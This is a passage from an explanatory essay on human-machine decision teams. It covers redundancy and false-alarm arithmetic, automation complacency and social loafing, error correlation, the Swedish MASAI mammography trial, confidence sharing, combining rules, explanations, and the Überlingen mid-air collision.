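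The midpoint is a convention rather than a measured value, and its inventors meant it for people, not for a person and a machine. The calculation should start with the more reliable member, because starting with the other can give an impossible result. Suppose it starts with the 10% of hazards that the person misses. The formula then has the machine missing 50.5% of these, so both would miss 5.05% of all hazards, although the machine misses only 1% in total.

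All five levels also assume that one failure makes another at least as likely as before. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) contrasts them with the full range of dependence, which includes negative dependence, where one failure makes another less likely. A person who was especially good at spotting what the machine overlooks would bring the joint misses below 0.1%. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. This seems a better starting point for a human and a machine too, since a designer who knows why both would miss the same hazard can try to address the cause.

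### Acting on either alarm

These figures depend on someone acting whenever either member raises an alarm. Under this rule, a hazard gets through only if both members miss it. The better member misses all of those hazards too, so the pair can't miss more than the better member would alone, however strongly their errors are correlated.

It might seem to follow that a second pair of eyes can never hurt, but the rule also adds up false alarms. If each member raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases, and they do so independently, the pair's rate is

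1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

Suppose there are 10,000 cases, of which 100 are hazards. The machine alone misses 1 hazard and raises 495 false alarms. With the person added, the pair misses 0.1 hazards on average and raises about 965 false alarms. Adding the person therefore catches 0.9 more hazards but raises 470 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is at least as bad as about 520 false alarms. That may be true of a missed bomb in a suitcase, but surely not of a missed spelling mistake. The pair also makes almost twice as many total errors as the machine alone, even though it misses fewer hazards than either member.

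The team could instead act only when both members raise the alarm. False alarms then fall to 0.25%, but the pair misses 10.9% of hazards, more than either member alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* calls the two rules diagnostic alertness and diagnostic skepticism. Alertness is more accurate for common conditions, and skepticism for rare ones.

The guarantee about misses also depends on each member working as well as it would alone. A machine usually does, but a person may not. Suppose a person alone misses 5% of hazards and a machine alone misses 20%. If she stays as careful and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. But if she relaxes and misses 30% of the hazards that the machine does not flag, the pair misses 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, which is more than she missed alone.

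In general, let h be the share of hazards she misses alone, m the share the machine misses, and h′ the share of the machine's misses that she also misses when working with it. The pair does worse than she did alone if

h′ > h/m

Here the limit is 5/20, or 25%. If the machine missed only 1%, she could stop looking and the pair would still miss fewer hazards than she did alone, but it would do no better than the machine without her.

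### Does a backup make people careless?

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that compares people with and without a machine to back them up. Eighty students did pilot-like tasks, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that signaled when a gauge or the map required them to press a button. The aid gave no signal for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18.

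The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate. They also underestimated its reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so their lapses didn't come from overestimating the aid. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although a quick look at the gauges or the map would have revealed the errors.

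Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid was right on 88. Students with the aid therefore did better than students alone, but hardly better than someone who always followed the aid would have.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone with the aid and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The comparison with individuals is a little unfair to the pairs, because the co-pilot also had to work through multiplication problems.

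Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor showing the word "Verify" with each one made a significant difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events.

The experiment didn't record where people looked, so it can't show whether having a partner made them look less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, which included monitoring an automatic system through 144 trials. They could check each of its diagnoses by clicking to reveal two readings. Participants who believed they were solely responsible checked 112 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for those who believed the person at the next desk was monitoring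 the same system.

Psychologists call this *social loafing*, putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone. Together, the two partners checked 125 diagnoses. If both had been as diligent as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half of the gain expected from adding a second person. The remaining advantage over one person was not statistically significant, which Cymek and colleagues take as a reason to doubt the value of a second monitor. With so few participants, though, the advantage could still be real. Because the automatic system never failed, the experiment measured how many diagnoses people checked rather than how many failures they caught.

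*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on whether two people monitor automation better than one. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners combined did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and two did better than one. So sharing a task probably doesn't make loafing unavoidable. An employer who wants two people to monitor a machine should probably record what each of them catches.

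The same may be true when the partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while students without it found 4.2.

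Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board, but the students with the robot apparently paid less attention to what they saw. If this is right, a supervisor can't detect the problem by timing inspections or tracking where people look. A better test would be to insert known defects, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

The robot still helped. It found 91 of the 96 defects, while students working without it found about 80%. If the students left its correct marks in place, each pair found about 94. The students became less careful, but the pair still did better than either member alone, and with full attention it would have found only about one more defect.

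People who share a task do not always loaf. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. Those who had a partner but could not see the partner's marks searched as long and as thoroughly as those working alone. Two partners together found 6.4 of every nine targets, compared with 3.6 for one person, a slightly larger gain than independent searches would give. False alarms rose from 1.6 to 3.0 over the 320 images, close to the doubling expected when either person's mark counts.

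In a second experiment, second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They searched for less time than the first inspectors but raised fewer false alarms and found about as many targets. Two inspectors together still found more targets than one alone. Cymek also describes an earlier study of document checking in which second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one.

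Hiding the first member's answer therefore seems to keep the second member from putting in less effort, but it takes more time than showing the answer. The document study also suggests that people check least carefully when the machine is very good. Carelessness then does the least harm on average because there are few errors left to catch, but someone whose only job is to catch them may catch hardly any.

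### When both fail on the same cases

Two team members with no contact can still miss the same hazards, because some hazards are hard for everyone to spot. *Error correlation* is the degree to which a human and a machine fail on the same cases.

Suppose half of a set of scans are easy and half are hard. A radiologist and a program each get 2% of the easy scans wrong and 38% of the hard ones, so each is wrong on 20% overall. Within each half, their errors are independent. Over the whole set, both are wrong on

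½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.38² = 7.2%

of the scans, nearly twice the 4% that one would get by multiplying 20% by 20%.

If p and q are the error rates of the two members and φ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

pq + φ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

A seemingly weak correlation can matter a great deal when errors are rare. For the machine that misses 1% of hazards and the person who misses 10%, a φ of only 0.15 raises joint misses from 0.1% to 0.55%, the same rate as under "high dependence". Even if the person missed every hazard that the machine missed, φ would be only 0.30. Reporting how often both members are wrong is therefore more informative than reporting the correlation.

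When a pair must choose between its members' answers, it can't be right if both answers are wrong, so the share of cases where both members err limits the pair's accuracy. Confidence scores, explanations and careful weighing can help the pair get closer to that limit, but can't raise it.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* reports the counts needed to calculate this ceiling for its seven medical studies. Clinicians gave their first answers before seeing the machine's, so neither set of answers influenced the other.

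| Task | Both wrong if independent | Both actually wrong | Ceiling | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 4.7% | 4.9% | 95% | 88% |
| Knee MRI | 4.7% | 5.4% | 95% | 77% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 3.5% | 5.4% | 95% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 4.5% | 7.1% | 93% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 4.3% | 10.3% | 90% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 6.3% | 13.0% | 87% | 80% |
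| Heart traces (ECG) | 12.2% | 20.1% | 80% | 66% |

In all seven studies, the human and the machine were wrong together at least as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and in the colorectal study about twice as often. In the five studies with a simulated machine, the overlap partly reflects which errors the researchers gave it. The spinal and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and their results were very different. Errors in the spinal study were nearly independent, but that may be luck because the study used only 12 images.

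A pair with a high ceiling can still perform badly. Radiologists reading knee scans had almost as much room for improvement as orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays, but they introduced more errors into the machine's answers than they corrected. Most of the pairs fell at least ten points short of their ceiling, so their more pressing problem was choosing between the two answers.

The ceiling is not absolute, because a person can reject an answer that both members gave. In the colorectal study, the clinician and the machine made the same mistake 1,371 times, and in 245 of those cases the clinician then switched to the right answer. But in another 173 cases, the clinician abandoned a right answer that matched the machine's, so the net gain was only 72 out of 10,580 decisions.

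Shared errors may not disappear as machines improve. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, the figure was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer.

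The program improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers were probably invisible at screening, so no reader could have found all of them. Still, higher overall accuracy is weak evidence that a machine is a better backup. A hospital that wants a backup should check how many of its own radiologists' misses the new version would catch.

### How different do the members have to be?

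In 2022, Mark Steyvers and colleagues built a statistical model of the trade-off between accuracy and error correlation. They combined people's judgments of distorted photographs with those of image classifiers and showed that a less accurate member can still improve the pair if the difference in accuracy is not too large. The difference must be smaller when the two members' judgments are more strongly correlated.

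Averaging two numerical estimates shows why. Suppose a doctor and a program both estimate the size of a tumour, and neither tends to be too high or too low. Let the typical error of the less accurate member be k times that of the more accurate one, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Their plain average is more accurate than the better member if

k² + 2ρk < 3

If the two members' errors are uncorrelated, the weaker member's errors can be up to 1.73 times as large as the better member's before a simple average of their estimates does worse than the better member alone. The limit falls to 1.30 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.05 with a correlation of 0.9. A fairly poor judge whose errors differ from the machine's can therefore help the team more than a good judge who makes the same mistakes as the machine.

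Later work has moved away from such models. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* argues that they rest on strong assumptions, such as bell-shaped distributions, and yield conditions for synergy only as a by-product of fitting the model. Its own conditions depend only on how often each member corrects the other, not on how either member thinks. They are safer because they assume less, but they can't predict how an untested pair will perform, whereas a good statistical model might.

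The machines have also changed since 2022, when image classifiers made many mistakes that people could easily have corrected. If a machine is wrong only 1% of the time, even a perfect partner can add no more than one percentage point of accuracy, though that gain may be well worth having where an error can kill someone.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening has long relied on redundancy. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could take over part of this work. It is probably the best example so far of a successful human-machine team.

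*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

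| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support therefore found more cancers without causing more false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

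The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. There were 82 in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, a reduction of 12%. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial met its goal.

The increase in the share of cancers found is harder to interpret, though it looks more impressive. Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have found many of them at the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* views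 the additional detections favourably because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The arrangement provides a second radiologist only for the women most likely to have cancer, where redundancy is most useful, while the AI examines everyone's images. The radiologists could see the AI's marks, so they may well have searched less carefully elsewhere in the image. The trial didn't isolate that effect, but its results include any harm from it because the trial compared whole ways of working. Laboratory studies that add up the scores of readers who worked separately leave out such harm.

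The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept the team members more independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This method did better than conventional reading. Radiologists at the meeting can also dismiss many of the false alarms that come from acting on any reader's suspicion, but meetings take up their time.

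MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists who did not. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that radiologists with AI support did better than pairs without it, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done by itself.

Evidence on AI alone comes from other studies. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, counting cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months. The AI found 54.1% of them and the first human reader found 43.7%. The AI would also have recalled slightly more women without cancer, 5.7% compared with 4.8%. This was a different program, and the comparison is with a single reader, so it doesn't show what the radiologists added in Sweden. Researchers could investigate that by checking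 which women the Swedish AI would have recalled on its own, using the trial's stored images. But a woman whom only the AI would have recalled may not have had further tests, so researchers would have to wait to see whether a cancer appeared.

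## Communication and knowing who is right

When two members make different mistakes, one of them is often right where the other is wrong, but the pair gains from this only if it can tell which one to believe. On yes-or-no questions, every disagreement has one right side. Let w be the share of disagreements in which the better member is right, and q the share that the pair settles correctly. If the pair never rejects an answer that both members gave, it beats its best member exactly when

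q > w

The radiologist and her program disagreed on 22 scans, and the program was right on 16 of them. To beat the program, she would have had to choose the correct answer on more than 73% of those scans, but she did so on 50%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people judged things such as skin lesions, hotel reviews and doctored videos with advice from an AI. People's first answers conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. They switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so these figures imply that people settled roughly 52% of them correctly and would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

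### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a program reads 100 scans, gets 80 right, and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but the confidence scores don't show the radiologist which 20 answers are wrong. Another program also gets 80 right, but reports 70% confidence on each of those and 60% on each of its 20 errors. It is poorly calibrated, since it is always right at 70% and always wrong at 60%, but a radiologist who noticed the pattern could find every error.

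The second program has high *metacognitive sensitivity*, the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. One way to measure it is to repeatedly draw one right and one wrong answer at random and count how often the right answer came with more confidence. A score of 50% means confidence carries no information about correctness. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses this ability, as a separate quantity alongside accuracy and error correlation, to set limits on what a team can achieve.

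Xu and colleagues found a case where a model's confidence didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They rescaled the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated in its answers to better match how often it was right. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence still scored about 50% on this measure. Rescaling can lower an overconfident 95% to a more accurate 70%, but it can't make the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

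### Two people and a faint signal

Even if both members know when they are likely to be right, they still have to tell each other. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied what two people need to share to see better together than either does alone. Both partners watched two brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each partner said which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

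In a simple version of their model, each person's impression is a number x, which is positive if the second display seemed to contain the odd patch. This number equals the true difference in contrast, c, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. A person's sensitivity, s, is 1/σ, so smaller errors mean higher sensitivity. Dividing the impression by its typical error gives z = x/σ. The sign of z is the person's answer, and its size is their confidence.

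Suppose the partners share only their answers and their confidence, and side with whoever is more confident. This is the same as adding z₁ and z₂ and looking at the sign. Each z has an average of sc and a standard deviation of 1, so the sum has an average of (s₁ + s₂)c and a standard deviation of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

(s₁ + s₂)/√2

If the partners could share their full evidence, meaning both the impression and how reliable it is, they could give more weight to the better observer. The best weights are the sensitivities themselves. The weighted sum s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ has an average of (s₁² + s₂²)c and a standard deviation of √(s₁² + s₂²), which gives a sensitivity of

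√(s₁² + s₂²)

Bahrami and colleagues compared these formulas with two simpler possibilities. For a pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, and another with 1 and 0.3, the four models predict:

| What the partners use | Pair's sensitivity | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, with a coin toss if they differ | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Answers, and knowledge of who is better overall | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
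| Answers and confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Full evidence | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

For two similar observers, sharing confidence is almost as good as sharing everything. For two very different ones, it makes the pair worse than the better observer. The break-even point is where the pair's sensitivity equals that of the better observer, s₁:

(s₁ + s₂)/√2 = s₁, so s₂/s₁ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

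The loss arises because a poor observer's random errors can feel as convincing as a good observer's real evidence. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity of 1 has a z of +1.0 and one with a sensitivity of 0.3 has a z of −1.5. If they follow the more confident partner, they choose the first display. If they weight each z by the observer's sensitivity, the sum is 1 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55, and they choose the second.

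In the first experiment, with 15 pairs of similar ability, the pairs were more sensitive than their better members. On each trial of the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to either partner's display, to both or to neither. When only one partner had the noise, the pairs did not reliably outperform the better partner. In most cases where one partner's sensitivity was less than 40% of the other's, the pair did worse than the better partner. The results fitted the confidence formula and were below the full-evidence formula's predictions.

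Two more experiments tested the effects of talking and of learning the right answers separately. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. But pairs who talked did better than their better member, even without ever learning the right answers.

Bahrami and colleagues concluded that people of very different ability should avoid collaborating and rely on the better one. That seems too strong, because the noise in their second experiment moved unpredictably between partners and neither knew about it, so they had no chance to learn whose judgment to discount. Two colleagues whose abilities differ consistently might learn this.

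### From two people to a person and a machine

The arithmetic applies to any two members whose errors are independent. Suppose half of a set of scans show a tumour, and a radiologist is right on 80% of the scans and a program on 99%. Her sensitivity is 36% of the program's, which is below the break-even point. If they follow whoever is more confident, they get 98.7% right, slightly less than the program alone. If they weighted each one's confidence by sensitivity, they would get 99.3% right.

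However, people may not share confidence with a machine as well as they do with each other. Bahrami's pairs of people matched the confidence formula. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who judged coloured dots with a program's help, did far worse than the same formula, which in their study is called "equal weighting".

One possible reason is that confidence has no fixed scale. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same word or number can mean very different things from different people. Human partners seem to adjust to each other, and *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes how their confidence ratings move closer together over repeated trials. A program usually doesn't adapt its ratings to its user, so the user has to do all the adjusting. If the program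 gives only an answer, its user is in much the same position as the partners who could exchange only their choices.

Conversation isn't always necessary. *Does interaction matter?* cites a study in which taking the more confident opinion did better than either member alone, even though the two never interacted. Machines also have an advantage over two strangers looking at striped patches, because a hospital can test a program on thousands of stored scans, learn how reliable its confidence is, and weight it accordingly.

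### There is no free lunch

Without such a record, even perfect calibration guarantees very little. Peng and colleagues proved that no fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as even the less accurate member, unless the rule nearly always follows the same member. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions scored by the share of correct answers, and deterministic rules that choose an answer from the two members' probabilities alone. It also holds for more than two members, so majority voting has no such guarantee either.

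The proof works by building a set of cases in which a given rule fails. Suppose a doctor and a program estimate the chance that each patient is ill, and the rule is to average the two estimates and call the patient ill if the result is above 50%:

| Patients | Doctor | Program | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 80% | 55% | well |
| 3 | 30% | 100% | 65% | ill |
| 28 | 100% | 80% | 90% | ill |

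Both are calibrated. The doctor gives ten patients a 30% chance of illness, and three of them are ill. The program gives 35 patients an 80% chance, and 28 of them are ill. Alone, the doctor is right about 35 of the 38 patients and the program about 31. The rule is wrong about the seven well patients, so it is right about 31, fewer than the doctor and the same number as the program.

If we add another 38 patients with the doctor's and the program's columns swapped, both members remain calibrated, and each is correct on 66 (35 + 31) of the 76 patients. The rule is correct on only 62, so it does worse than both. Peng and colleagues show how to construct a case like this for every rule that does not always follow the same member.

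The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that averaging will usually fail. It also depends on the scoring rule. If the team reports a probability and the penalty is its squared distance from the truth, averaging never does worse than the less accurate member. The theorem also doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers.

A team can avoid the theorem's limit by using knowledge about the particular case, because the theorem covers only rules that treat any two patients with the same pair of probabilities alike. Suppose the seven well patients in the table have old scars that the program mistakes for disease. A doctor who knows about the scars can reject the program's 80% for those patients and accept it for others. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* also lets the final decision depend on the situation, but it describes the theorem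 as covering rules that use only the members' overall accuracy. The theorem is stronger, because it covers rules that use both members' probabilities in every case.

Peng and colleagues suggest that one member could make all the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This approach is guaranteed to work only if the second member is never wrong when certain, so being 95% sure is not enough. Few doctors could say they have never been certain and wrong.

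### Where useful differences come from

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, attribute synergy to two kinds of difference between team members. They may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the program has only the scan. They may also differ in what they can do with the same information, as when a program detects tiny variations in an image that a person would miss.

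Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment on each kind. In one, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates, and then gave their final estimates. The AI knew each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants had only these facts, and others also saw a photograph.

In the other experiment, 144 people identified the objects in 15 distorted images, with advice from one of two AIs. The researchers trained the first AI in the ordinary way and the second partly on people's answers, to make it more accurate on images that people find hard. Both AIs were wrong on 4 of the 15 images.

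| Task | Error of people alone | Error of AI alone | Error of pair | Gain over people | Gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, no photo | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 | $91,187 | $2,985 |
| Houses, with photo | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 | $52,501 | $15,071 |
| Images, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 5.3 points | 1.9 points |
| Images, second AI | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 14.9 points | 12.1 points |

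The house-price results show why it matters whether the team's gain is measured against people alone or the AI alone. The photograph reduced the gain over people alone, because people who had it needed less help. But it raised the gain over the AI alone from an amount that could be due to chance to about 9% of the AI's error. Without the AI-only comparison, the photograph would have seemed to make the AI less useful.

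People also made better use of larger differences between themselves and the AI. Hemmer and colleagues calculated how much a pair could gain over the AI by taking the better of the two judgments in every case. People achieved 34% of this gain without the photograph and 45% with it. They achieved 58% with the ordinary image AI and 89% with the second one. Perhaps a large difference in ability makes it easier to see who is right, as when someone who clearly recognises a blurred dog easily rejects the answer "oven".

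These gains may be larger or smaller with other houses and images. There were only 15 of each, and the researchers picked the images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them. The second AI was wrong on 34% of the full set of test images, compared with 27% for the ordinary one.

Team members' different strengths aren't always so easy to recognize. In the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, people were good at spotting warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine computer operations. This difference should produce synergy. But the model's confidence didn't indicate when it was wrong, so the researchers couldn't exploit the difference by using confidence to choose between the answers.

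### Leaving the merging to a formula

If people are poor at deciding whom to believe, a formula could do it for them. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, collected separate judgments from people and machines and merged them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. For a choice between options A and B, the idea is to calculate

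w_H x_H + w_M x_M

where each x is a member's confidence, positive for A and negative for B. The method learns the weights w from cases with known answers. If the sum is positive, the team chooses A.

Suppose the machine's weight is 3 and the human's is 1. If the machine favours A with a confidence of 0.2 and the human favours B with a confidence of 0.9, the sum is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and the team chooses B. If the machine's confidence is 0.5 instead, the sum is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 and the team chooses A. The less accurate member therefore decides only when it is confident and the other is not.

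Yáñez and colleagues merged the answers and confidence ratings of neuroscientists and language models, who each saw two versions of a study's summary, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The three models, all versions of Llama 2, were more accurate than the 171 experts. Adding an expert's judgment still improved every team, whether it had one, two or three models, so pairs of one expert and one model beat their best member, the model. When the researchers merged the answers without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

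On distorted photographs, adding a person also improved every team of machines, but the confidence ratings made no difference to the human-machine teams. Apparently, it was enough to know how much weight to give each member overall.

This success is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the formula learns its weights from past cases in which both members' answers and the truth are known. But it may not extend to teams with a large gap in ability. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not the best available and questions on which the models' lead over people was smaller. Xu and colleagues used a stronger model and untrained participants, and their merging methods relied on the model for 93% to 99% of items and barely improved on it.

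Another way to avoid relying on people's judgment of advice is to ask a second person. In the arrangement that Berger and colleagues tested, a person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, another person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Let h be each person's accuracy and m the machine's. If all three err independently on yes-or-no questions, the arrangement beats the machine when

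(h/(1 − h))² > m/(1 − m)

With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the people have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Using a second person as a tiebreaker did better than showing people the AI's advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, compared with 34% for people who had already committed to another answer. They were worse at rejecting the AI's errors, but those were less common. Where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, the tiebreaker only narrowed the gap. The arrangement also needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the researchers simulated it from answers that people had given separately, so it is not yet known whether it works with real teams.

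### Do explanations help people judge advice?

Another remedy is to help users recognise bad advice by showing how the machine reached it. If a program labels a mole cancerous and highlights a ruler at the edge of the photograph, a doctor can see that something has gone wrong. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

On average, explanations seem to add little. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People with an AI's advice and explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so even this small advantage may be exaggerated. These results don't show whether people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues made that comparison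 and found no benefit from explanations.

In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then its explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the roughly 76% that the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. The explanation then misled them by making them more confident but no more accurate.

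Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on 122 items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% alone to 38.3% with this help. The model alone scored 37.7%, so the team beat its best member by 0.6 points, or less than one item.

Most of the improvement came on items the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 points on items the model got wrong, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues see this difference as a sign of over-reliance. But people did not become less accurate when the model was wrong, so the difference may only show that wrong suggestions are less helpful than right ones.

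People might need practice before they can use explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people received explanations without this feedback, teams did worse than their best member (g = −0.31). When they received both, teams seemed to do better (g = 0.3), but the estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

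People plausibly need to see an explanation fail a few times before they can recognise a bad one. But none of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. The people who judged coloured dots learned the right answer after every image and still made poor use of the program, so feedback alone is evidently not enough. They had no explanations, so that experiment doesn't test feedback and explanations together. Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory, because a radiologist may not learn for months or years that she missed a cancer.

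## Coordination and the division of work

Two members who know which of them is right can still fail if both act at once, or if each waits for the other. Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston defined *coordination* in the 1990s as managing dependencies between activities. Two activities are dependent if, for example, both need the same doorway or one can't start until the other has finished. People mostly coordinate by communicating, but they can share information without settling who acts on it. Two people who meet in a corridor, for example, can see each other and still step to the same side.

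### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

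Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. TCAS first warns a crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate to give opposite instructions.

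The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the automatic conflict warnings on his screen and his direct phone lines to neighbouring control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
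| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent to the controller |
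| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled back on the controls for a moment, then pushed forward again after the controller repeated his instruction.

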